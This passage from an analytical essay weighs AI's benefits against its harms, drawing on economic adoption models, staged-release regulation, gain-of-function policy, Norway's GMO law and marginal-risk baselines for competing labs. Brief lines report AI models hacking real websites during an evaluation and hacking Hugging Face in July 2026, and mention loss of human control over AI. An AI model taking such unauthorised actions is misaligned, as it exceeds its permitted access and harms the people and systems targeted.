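where η is the probability that it can't. In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 5%), and η is one half. An industry that switched at once would therefore have a 0.5% chance in the first year of being trapped in a disaster. After 20 years without one, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

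The best rate of adoption in this model is very slow. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, all industries should have adopted it after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its quality, and because a few years' delay sacrifices little when later gains will be enormous. This applies mainly to the most dangerous industries. With the same inputs, the formula has the safest industries switching after about 9 years if growth is fast and about 18 years if it is slow.

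Companies left to themselves adopt the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator could correct this with a separate tax for each industry. If that is impractical, the regulator could keep the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

The long delays depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies are equally good at the start, so switching brings no immediate gain to offset the risk. They also discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent loss is worth 500 times its first-year value if damage grows by 3.8% a year, but about 71 times if it grows by 2.6%. If damage is small compared with what the technology produces, the surprising result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret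 their conclusions with caution.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology, and sooner if more people use it. If they can reverse adoption, it can be best to adopt the technology everywhere at once, even when the first year is likely to bring a loss. Suppose the possible harm in the example above is $60 billion a year instead of $45 billion. Hosting the model then has an expected cost of $2 billion in the first year, but the second year is still worth $8 billion because the developer will withdraw a harmful model. If adoption is irreversible, caution is again warranted, and Gans finds that for some intermediate levels of risk it is best to adopt the technology only partially at first.

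Neither assumption about learning fits AI perfectly. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model finds software flaws, but they will learn how it affects students' ability to write only once it is widely used.

### Testing on a limited number of users first

A regulator may want to learn from a model's use without exposing everyone to the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses a rule under which a developer must first try a risky model on a limited group before the regulator approves or withdraws it. The paper's economic model has one developer and two periods. Using AI may harm people who don't use it, and the developer is more optimistic about this than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

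If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it permits a test on

κ × (αΛN ÷ κ)^(1/(1 − α))

people, up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the whole population, κ is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning something, and α, which is below 1, describes how quickly the chance of learning rises with the number of testers. Λ compares the future value of the information with the net cost of exposing one more person.

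Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is one half, and the regulator puts Λ at 0.01. The best test has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of producing useful information. An optimistic developer that puts Λ at 0.02 would choose 1 million users. In this model, a developer tests a product it considers risky, but it exposes too many people and may then release a product that does more harm than good.

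Taxes don't fix this when the developer and regulator disagree. An optimistic developer that has to pay for harm after it happens expects to pay little and carries on. A tax set in advance would have to depend on what the developer believes, and the developer would misreport this to pay less. Requiring testing before approval works better because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

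Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict its own product to learn about the risks. They now cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of such a restriction. If release can't be reversed at all, testing has no value in their model, and the regulator either permits or forbids each product. A developer can often avoid that situation by hosting an AI model for a trial period before publishing its weights.

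All of these models treat the benefit as known and only the harm as uncertain. Acemoglu and Lensman fix the new technology's rate of improvement, while Gans fixes the value of each use, as do Guerreiro and colleagues. So the models are much more useful for discovering harms than for valuing applications nobody has thought of.

Small trials are also bad at finding rare uses, a practical version of Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. If 1 user in 100,000 would discover a particular application, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it. With a million users, somebody is almost certain to find it. The same is true of a rare misuse, so wide release is the best way to discover both, though it does the least to limit the damage from misuse.

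### What AI had achieved by late 2026

In the best-known forecast of AI's benefits, his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Redwood Research's sceptical analysis, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, quotes Anthropic's expectation that such AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 and would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering.

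Mathematics has come closest to this forecast. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled other central questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A computer could check it within a day, whereas researchers need years to find out whether a drug works in patients, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about how soon new treatments will arrive. The proof is already a benefit in itself to mathematicians, but nobody knows yet whether it will have practical uses.

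The main medical result came from simulated patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, also from October 2026, compares a system called MAI-DxO with a group of doctors, both working through cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

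This is strong evidence of a capability, but the study itself didn't benefit any patients. Suppose the difference on emergency cases carried over to a real hospital, so that 330 more patients in every 1,000 were diagnosed correctly. If the correct diagnosis changed the treatment for a fifth of those 330, and the new treatment helped half of the patients who received it, 33 people would benefit. The estimate would fall if the hospital's doctors did better than those in the study, as they might when they can examine the patient, or if staff ignored the system.

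Software verification is closer to a benefit people have already received. Anthropic's October 2026 post *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 free software libraries. Verifying one operating system kernel had previously taken experts 20 person-years. In some cases Claude fixed bugs first, and anyone who installs the corrected version is immediately better protected. But the proofs cover only particular properties, and some apply only to inputs up to a fixed size. Their value depends on how many attacks they prevent, which nobody has measured.

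The World Health Organization's Ebola report, which Claude helped staff write in under an hour, is a far smaller intellectual achievement than any of these. But people already had the finished report, while the diagnostic system had not yet helped anyone through that study.

The 2026 results should therefore raise anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will contribute to important discoveries. They don't yet test Amodei's forecast, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in early 2027, nobody can show that the forecast is wrong until about 2037. The number of new treatments entering and passing clinical trials would give an earlier indication.

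### The same standard for benefits and harms

Critics object that people accept speculative benefits from AI more readily than speculative harms. Some prominent arguments do have this fault. Thierer presumes that the benefits of innovation will be large but wants harm to be highly probable before anyone takes precautions. Anthropic's policy calls for far more evidence about risks than about benefits.

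Others make the opposite mistake. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must consider disasters that have never happened, but can't use the value of future cures to justify accepting a higher risk. Acemoglu and Lensman took an existential risk estimate of about 10% from a survey of AI experts, doubled it to allow for lesser disasters, and assumed damage of one to five times an industry's output. These inputs are at least as speculative as the growth forecasts on the benefit side of their model. The objection is fair against particular authors, but it isn't true of the debate as a whole.

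For each effect, good or bad, an even-handed analyst can ask how much of the path from the model to the people affected has been observed. Effects supported by the same kind of evidence should then be treated the same way.

| What people have observed | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The effect itself | Health staff finish an Ebola report in under an hour | A model under evaluation hacks three real websites |
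| A capability that could lead to it | Correct diagnoses of simulated patients | Finding software flaws that attackers could exploit |
| Only an argument that it could happen | AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years | Humanity permanently loses control of AI |

An analyst may leave out everything in the bottom row, or include all of it with stated probabilities, but shouldn't include only one column, because that choice can decide the result. The treatment in the earlier example was worth $20 billion once, and the model in the break-even example added $16 billion a year in expected losses from a pandemic. If one model had both effects and was used for two years, counting only the treatment would give a gain of $20 billion, counting only the pandemic would give a loss of $32 billion, and counting both would give a loss of $12 billion, before adding the everyday benefits.

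Benefits and harms can be held to the same standard of evidence and still carry different weight in the decision. Someone who supports a risk ceiling can accept that the evidence for a future cure is as strong as the evidence for a future pandemic, and still refuse the gamble because a pandemic can't be undone. But neither that person nor a developer that counts the cure should dismiss either outcome merely because it hasn't happened yet.

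## How open-ended benefits were judged in virus research and genetic engineering

Officials in other fields have had to weigh uncertain benefits against contested dangers. In the United States, they had to decide whether to fund gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other microbes new and sometimes more dangerous abilities to study them. Norwegian law requires officials to consider whether a genetically modified organism would benefit society.

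### The pause on virus experiments

In 2012, two teams led by the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve naturally to cause a pandemic. Supporters expected the answer to improve surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared the new virus would escape or somebody would copy it.

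After mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 at government laboratories, the US government in October 2014 paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to judge such proposals in future.

Existing estimates of the danger were of little help because they differed by a factor of more than a million. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis commissioned for the board, reports that the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did this work. Fouchier started from the same data but allowed for his own laboratory's precautions, and he expected one such pandemic every 33 billion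 years.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, then hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits in eight months. Its summary, in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), calculates the risk of an accident as

chance of an infection outside the laboratory × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak

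Gryphon estimated the first term with fault trees, which trace the combinations of human error and equipment failure that could let a virus out. It estimated the other two with models of how diseases spread.

NIH had wanted an absolute figure for the risk, but Gryphon could only compare altered viruses with natural ones. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*, explain that human error was the main source of risk and almost nobody had measured how often it occurred. A worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. The only error rates they found from biological laboratories came from a study of animal bites to veterinary technicians, so they took others from aerospace and nuclear power.

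The comparison still showed that a flu strain would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as past pandemic strains and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. But a relative figure can't show whether that risk is acceptable, and Ritterson and Casagrande admit that the lack of an absolute figure left the question unresolved.

### Why the benefits stayed in words

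Gryphon collected every published argument for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists who work on vaccines, drugs and surveillance. It then asked whether other methods could provide the same benefits.

| Experiment | Expected benefit | Gryphon's finding on alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Making flu viruses grow faster | More vaccine, sooner | No other way to improve production in the near term |
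| Making viruses resist drugs in development | Testing and approval of new drugs | Essential |
| Making animal flu viruses more transmissible | Judging which strains threaten people | Helpful, but other data contribute more |
| Making coronaviruses more virulent | Ideas for new drugs and vaccines | Other methods can also be used |

Gryphon didn't convert any of this into a number of lives saved. Rocco Casagrande, who led the work, told the board in September 2015 that there wasn't enough data. The number would have required an estimate for every step between a ferret experiment and a patient, and critics disputed most of those steps. The strain that emerges in nature may differ from the one made in the laboratory. Surveillance may miss it until it is too late, and vaccine makers may be unwilling to stockpile anything before a pandemic begins.

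Inglesby told the board that Gryphon had presented claims about benefits as facts, although most of the people it interviewed supported the research or worked for institutions that did. He wanted vaccine companies to say in public whether they needed the most dangerous experiments, which almost none had done. He also objected that Gryphon had judged risks over five years but set no time limit on benefits. Fouchier complained instead that the assessment left out long-term benefits and research with no particular application in mind. He concluded that nobody could weigh the risks and benefits objectively.

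Inglesby's most telling criticism was that the category was too broad. He accepted that growing vaccine viruses faster was useful, and pointed out that the technique usually weakens them. Grouping those experiments with the creation of new pandemic strains made the field look more beneficial and less dangerous than the work people were worried about. Gryphon's results support him, since the benefit it found hardest to replace came from some of the least alarming experiments.

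Uncertainty about whether results in animals applied to people could weaken claims of both benefit and risk. Critics argued that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people, so the experiments had taught scientists little about pandemics. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall replied that, if so, there was equally little reason to think the virus was dangerous.

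### Selgelid's ethical analysis

Selgelid thinks even perfect estimates wouldn't have settled the matter, because people also disagree about how much risk to accept for a given gain. He illustrates this with invented numbers for research on H5N1. Without the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. With the research, better control measures may reduce that toll, but there is also a 1.1% chance that an accident or attack starts a pandemic that could kill up to 2.5 billion. Expected deaths are then 9.66 million, so someone who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would go ahead.

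Selgelid doubts this is the right answer, since it can be reasonable to give up some expected benefit to avoid an especially terrible outcome. The result also depends heavily on the estimated risk. Accidents and attacks account for 2.66 million of the expected deaths in his example, and the research saves only 340,000 lives on balance. If the chance of an accident or attack were 13% higher, the research would no longer save lives on balance.

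He proposed eight considerations instead of a formula:

- how important the research question is
- whether the research is likely to answer it and do more good than harm
- whether anyone could get the same benefit with less risk
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- whether the people exposed share in the benefits and receive compensation for harm
- whether the decision reflects the public's values
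- how good the evidence is
- whether other countries accept the research

Each of these makes a project more or less acceptable, but none is a requirement. Selgelid deliberately drew no line between projects that officials should fund and those they shouldn't. This reflects how hard the problem is, but a funding agency has to either fund a project or reject it.

### From case-by-case review to a ban on funding

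The working group's draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) singled out experiments that could create a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended that a multidisciplinary panel review each of these before the government funded it, using a list of principles that the project would have to satisfy. The working group also found that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits did not justify their risks.

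The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review of this kind in December 2017, and the pause ended. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that the science was sound, that the potential benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could do the work safely, and that there was no feasible, equally effective way to answer the same question with less risk.

In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans (2018) argues that this last criterion is too narrow because it overlooks that different experiments can promote the same values. Perhaps only a dangerous experiment can show which mutations would let bird flu spread between mammals. But if people want that knowledge to save lives in a pandemic, a safer project to develop a vaccine against all flu strains might save as many. Applicants can nearly always pass a test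 of alternatives by defining the question narrowly enough.

By 2021 the department had reviewed only three projects, and the first two it cleared were bird flu projects from the laboratories behind the 2012 experiments. It didn't publish its reasoning, so outsiders couldn't tell how thoroughly the reviewers had looked for alternatives or checked the claimed benefits.

In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy that combined this review with older rules on research that other people could misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and told officials to revise or replace the policy. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025) notes that this gave universities'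 own biosafety committees a central role in identifying such research. The earlier federal board had included a bioethicist.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could seriously harm society. The seven include making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If a project might fall into one of these groups, the researchers and their institution must submit a full risk-benefit assessment. An independent federal body then checks that the project is not banned. The policy includes no test of whether a safer alternative exists.

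Officials have therefore done much of the weighing in advance, for whole classes of experiment. Some case-by-case weighing remains, because a footnote to the list of banned experiments says that any contribution to vaccines and treatments "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". A researcher and a reviewer could easily disagree about whether that footnote permits a particular project. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

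Huxiu also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which, critics point out, spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The suspension came from a general order, so it isn't evidence that anyone weighed the 40 projects individually and found their benefits too small.

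The new rules require stricter checks on claims about danger than on claims about benefit. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might be banned, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false answer. The rules don't require anyone to check, after a project ends, whether the promised vaccine or warning system appeared.

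### Norway's test of benefit to society

Under Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, officials may authorise the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will benefit society and is likely to promote sustainable development. The Act's purpose clause requires any use of these organisms to be ethically justifiable.

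The rules under the Act divide "benefit to society" into more specific questions: whether anyone wants or needs the product, whether it would help solve a problem in society, whether it is significantly better than similar products already on sale, and whether some alternative would solve the problem better. Officials consider only benefits within Norway here, and consider effects on other countries under sustainability.

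Getting answers has been difficult. Norway isn't in the European Union, but a product authorised there is automatically authorised in Norway unless the government prohibits it. Most companies therefore prepare their evidence for EU regulators, who concentrate on safety. In a presentation on these difficulties, Casper Linnestad, an official at Norway's environment ministry, listed the other places where officials looked for information, including scientific papers, national and international reports, and interested groups. They also put questions directly to the companies. (Applicants for clinical trials of modified medicines must submit their own assessment of benefit, ethics and sustainability, according to the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Required documentation*.)

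FNI's *Competing Knowledge Claims and GMO Assessment by the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board* (2007) found that Norway's clauses on benefit and sustainability gave it more room to refuse products than EU countries had. By 2017 Norway had prohibited nine products: two animal vaccines, a maize, a chicory, four oilseed rape products and a kit for detecting antibiotics in milk. In June that year the government prohibited four more, and the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition* (2017) explains the reasons in detail.

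Three of the four were oilseed rape lines for animal feed and industrial use. Their seeds can spill from lorries, survive in soil for years and cross with wild relatives. The Environment Agency found no demand for them in Norway and no trait that made them better for consumers there than ordinary oilseed rape. It also concluded that the cost to society of preventing spills outweighed the benefits, which is close to a net-benefit calculation that includes the cost of safeguards. But the Ministry based its ban mainly on the environmental risk.

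The wider criteria did change the result for the fourth, a maize called line 1507. The Agency found it as safe as other maize and advised against a ban. The Ministry accepted that it posed no increased risk in Norway but banned it anyway, more than 11 years after the EU had authorised it. The maize was engineered to tolerate a weedkiller withdrawn from the Norwegian market because of its effects on health and the environment. Many Norwegians thought it wrong to import a crop that exposed farm workers abroad to a chemical they wouldn't accept at home. The Ministry held that these ethical considerations "alone are sufficient grounds".

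The Ministry also said that the maize had no special benefit for Norwegian users and that it knew of nobody in the country who wanted it. Refusal was easy because almost nobody in Norway would lose anything. The case shows that a government will turn down a safe product on wider grounds, but it does not show that a government would turn down one that millions of people already used and valued.

Offering only a small benefit also did little to hurt an application when officials saw little to worry about. In the same round, the Ministry let in five carnations modified to change the colour of their petals, which seems unlikely to solve any social problem.

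### Challenges to the Norwegian law

Refusing a product for reasons other than safety can conflict with trade agreements. The Ministry defended the maize ban as a measure to protect public morality, which World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow. It relied on a case about the EU's ban on seal products, in which the WTO's appeal body accepted that a country may restrict imports for ethical reasons.

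Other critics see the extra questions as a burden that holds back useful technology. *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* (Myskja and Myhr, 2020) examines the case for keeping such questions now that researchers can edit genes precisely. One proposal, described in Inf'OGM's *Norway an upcoming revision of the GMO law*, would have required only notification for changes that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding. It would have kept the full assessment for organisms that combine genes from different species.

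An expert committee reported to the Norwegian government in 2023. Its members disagreed about much of the law, but all wanted to keep assessing benefit to society as part of a broader judgement of whether a product is ethically justifiable. Parliament voted to change the law in May 2025, and the changes took effect that October. GMWatch (2025) reported that a group campaigning for food without genetically modified ingredients said the law had kept its requirements on benefit, ethics and sustainability.

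### Where the comparison with a general-purpose model breaks down

Officials in the United States and Norway asked whether a safer alternative would provide the same benefit. From 2017, US funding formally depended on the answer, but there is no public sign that it decided a case. In Norway, ethics and environmental risk mattered more. Officials could ask the question because they knew the intended benefit. A virus experiment is meant to answer a stated question, and line 1507 was meant for feed and industrial processing.

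A general-purpose model has no single purpose of this kind, so an official who asked about safer alternatives would get a different answer for each use. A clerk repairing a spreadsheet could perhaps manage with ordinary software, a patient could wait to ask a doctor, and a biologist might have no substitute. Norway's question about demand would be too easy for a developer to answer, because a model with millions of users meets a demand even if it harms other people.

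US officials could also respond to Inglesby's criticism by funding the vaccine work and refusing the experiments that might start a pandemic, because these are separate projects with separate budgets. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't separate its uses this way. For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. A large benefit from one use can therefore hide a serious danger from another.

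The comparison works better for a narrow decision about a model, such as whether it should help users modify viruses. That ability has a purpose that can be described, and a reviewer could ask whether a specialised tool open only to vetted laboratories would serve it as well. The 2026 US policy doesn't decide this question. It doesn't ban purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make the agent, and it sets up a group of officials to monitor how AI and biology are being combined.

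## What the model should be compared with

Norway's officials compared a new maize with the maize already on sale. A frontier model has no such obvious baseline, and whether it passes can depend on which baseline is chosen.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. Over the following year, people would get $130 billion of benefit from AI of every kind and suffer $75 billion of expected harm. Last year's models account for $100 billion of that benefit and $30 billion of that harm, and people would go on using them if the developer held the new model back. There are at least four plausible baselines:

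- no AI at all
- existing models only
- a rival's equally capable model, which would come out four months later with weaker safeguards and do harm at a rate of $60 billion a year, compared with $45 billion for the developer's own
- the same model with narrower uses, which would keep $25 billion of the $30 billion of new benefit and cause only $10 billion of new harm

In the third baseline, the rival will cancel its launch if the developer releases first. If the developer holds back, people will use the rival's model for eight months of the year. Over those months, it will add two-thirds of $30 billion in benefit, or $20 billion, and two-thirds of $60 billion in harm, or $40 billion, to what existing models do.

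| Baseline, $ billion over the year | Benefit without the release | Harm without the release | Benefit the release adds | Harm it adds | Net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 130 | 75 | +55 | Passes |
| Existing models only | 100 | 30 | 30 | 45 | −15 | Fails |
| Rival's model after four months | 120 | 70 | 10 | 5 | +5 | Passes |
| Same model, narrower uses | 125 | 40 | 5 | 35 | −30 | Fails |

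The model shows a net benefit over having no AI only because its counted benefits include everything older models already do. That baseline is sensible for judging AI as a whole, but a poor one for judging a single release. A government that could stop every developer from going further should compare the model with existing ones, but a developer that controls only its own release has to consider what its rivals will do.

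If the full version fails against the narrower version, that shows only that the developer has a better option. The ICRP's principle requires a practice to have a positive net benefit, but not to be the best available. Compared with existing models, however, the narrower version would pass by $15 billion, while the full version fails. A developer that compares only full release with no release will miss this.

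The model passes when compared with the rival's model only if the rival cancels its launch. If the rival launches anyway, people who want to misuse AI can switch to its less protected model after four months, and the last eight months are equally harmful whether or not the developer went first. The release then adds $10 billion of benefit and $15 billion of harm, so it fails by $5 billion. "Somebody worse would have done it" is a good defence only if going first keeps people from using the worse product.

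### Benefit and harm need the same baseline

An analyst must measure the benefit and the harm from the same baseline. A developer breaks this rule if it claims the full $130 billion of benefit from AI but counts only the $5 billion of harm its model adds beyond the rival's, for a net gain of $125 billion. That is more than twice the largest net gain in the table. A critic can make the opposite mistake by counting all $75 billion of AI's harm but only the $10 billion of benefit the model adds beyond the rival's, for a net loss of $65 billion.

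People can easily make the mistake of subtracting harms from benefits that were measured against a different baseline, because they usually measure the two separately. The Stanford estimate of $183 billion in consumer surplus compares all generative AI with none, whereas a laboratory test may measure whether a new model helps people work with a virus more than a search engine does.

The same goes for qualitative arguments. If a developer says that its rivals would create the danger anyway, it should accept that those rivals would also find most of the cures.

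### Marginal risk in the open-weight debate

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in a dispute about whether developers should publish their models' weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected to studies that found open models dangerous without checking whether people could get the same help elsewhere. They wanted analysts to establish how large a threat already was, and how good the defences against it were, before estimating what an open model added. They concluded that the research then available was insufficient to show how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology.

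Comparing a model with existing tools was a useful correction. If a model gives advice on phishing that anyone can find in a minute on the web, publishing its weights adds little risk of phishing. But the added risk changes as models improve, and the baseline changes too, because each published model becomes one of the existing tools that analysts compare the next model with.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing an open model with existing tools and closed models, but warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, 20 releases multiply it by about 2.7, even though an analyst assessing each release separately would find only a small increase.

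A fixed baseline keeps the comparison from becoming more lenient every time somebody releases a stronger model. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The company's example of a world without such help is one in which people have only the best models of 2023.

### What open weights add

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer that publishes its models' weights. They divide the benefits of open weights into four kinds. The judgements in the last column of the table are rough, because the framework says only that restricted forms of release preserve many of the benefits.

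| Benefit | Example | Would access for vetted users preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight | Outsiders check a developer's claims about its model | Largely, if the developer doesn't choose only friendly auditors |
| Research | Safety researchers study the model's internal workings | For approved laboratories |
| Adoption and innovation | A clinic runs a model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building | For approved users who may download it |
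| Spreading power and benefits | People in a poorer country adapt and keep a model without a foreign company's permission | Mostly not |

If a closed model of equal ability is already on sale, people can use it to draft letters and fix spreadsheets. An open model adds to the benefit of those uses only by making them cheaper or available to more people. Its main added benefit is that people can inspect, change and keep it. This benefit may be large, but it is hard to measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic impact of advanced open models. They cite an estimate that open science is worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, which suggests that openness can be valuable but doesn't put a value on any AI model.

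A developer that releases a model in stages can use a narrower baseline. Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Before publishing the weights, a developer can ask what doing so would add to the access people already have, which is easier to answer than whether to release the model at all.

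### From existing tools to future rivals

Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with existing technologies, such as search engines and closed models. Anthropic extended the reasoning to whole companies. Its policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks of Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The policy then requires a comparison with competitors that covers Anthropic's future models as well as its present ones.

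A baseline that includes future models depends on forecasts. An analyst can test what a search engine reveals about a virus, but can only predict what a rival will release next spring and how well it will be protected. The word "unavoidably" may also be too strong, because a company can avoid some of the risk if it can persuade its rivals or legislators to act more carefully.

To guard against one abuse of this reasoning, Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is relatively small. Mowshowitz praised the August 2026 report for covering both absolute and marginal risk. Readers need both because a tiny marginal risk is reassuring only if the industry is safe.

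### How long rivals take to catch up

The evidence on this is patchy. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced an open model comparable to one of OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead within months, and DeepSeek soon came close again with an update. In 2026 David Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months.

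These figures are for groups of developers, but a company deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know the gap between itself and its closest rival. That gap is probably shorter among the leading American companies. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This suggests that several companies had reached roughly the same stage, though it doesn't measure the gap between them.

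A short gap matters less to the result than developers often imply. If the invented model's rival is just as harmful and will come out regardless, releasing the invented model four months earlier adds $10 billion of benefit and $15 billion of harm, and releasing it nine months earlier adds $22.5 billion of benefit and $33.8 billion of harm. The model fails in both cases, and the longer gap only makes the loss larger. For the model to pass, the developer has to show that the rival's model would be worse and that fewer people will use it if the developer goes first.

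### Five labs that each pass and together fail

An industry can also do more harm than good even when every company in it passes. Suppose five AI companies have similar models. One company alone would bring 100 units of benefit and 120 of harm. Each of the other four adds 5 units of benefit, perhaps through lower prices, and 3 of harm. They add so little because most customers and criminals could already use the first company's model.

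| Labs operating | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| Four | 115 | 129 | −14 |
| Five | 120 | 132 | −12 |

Each lab takes the other four as given and finds that its presence is worth 5 − 3, or plus 2. The same is true of whichever lab came first, because its customers would now go to the others. All five calculations are correct and add up to plus 10, but the industry's result is minus 12. Most of the harm comes from there being any such lab at all, and each lab leaves that harm out because the other four would cause it anyway.

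If one of the five labs withdraws, the result falls from minus 12 to minus 14. Dividing the industry's loss equally would assign each lab minus 2.4, which wrongly implies that each lab should leave even if the others stay. The result improves only if all five labs leave, and no lab can bring that about by itself.

Anyone who can decide for all five therefore has to apply the test to the industry as a whole. British ministers already do something similar when they judge a class of radiation uses rather than one company's machine.

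A single lab could still be right to leave if others might follow. If all five left, the result would improve by 12, but if one left alone, it would worsen by 2. Leaving therefore improves the expected result if the chance that the other four follow is above 1 in 7. Competitors are probably much less likely than that to abandon a very profitable business because one of them did, though a company's departure might also persuade a government to act.

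The example becomes hard to believe when extended to more labs. If each new lab kept adding 5 units of benefit and 3 of harm, a twelfth lab would make the industry's net benefit positive. Later entrants would probably add less benefit, and having more labs might intensify the race between them.

### Effects on rivals

A leading lab affects the world both through its own models and by influencing what other labs build. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists several ways this can happen. Other developers may break Anthropic's terms of service by training their models on the outputs of its models, which is called distillation. They may also obtain its trade secrets or work out its methods by studying its products. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole field, and its orders for computing power lead suppliers to build more.

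Anthropic wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. It also gives developers fewer chances to try out safeguards and governments less time to write rules. But it could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Very advanced AI could also arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And if computing hardware is still fairly scarce at that point, any sudden further acceleration would be smaller.

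The considerations on both sides are reasonable, but being unsure of their sum doesn't make it zero. Suppose one of the five labs is the leader, and its presence makes each of the other four race a little harder, adding 1 unit of harm apiece. The industry's result is then minus 16. If the leader withdrew, it would be minus 14, so the leader's presence is worth minus 2 instead of plus 2. If the leader's good example instead lowers the harm from each of the others by 1, the industry's result is minus 8 and the leader's presence is worth plus 6. A small effect on each rival can therefore determine whether a leading lab should exist.

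Even in the favourable case, the industry as a whole does more harm than good, although a lab can still be the best part of it.

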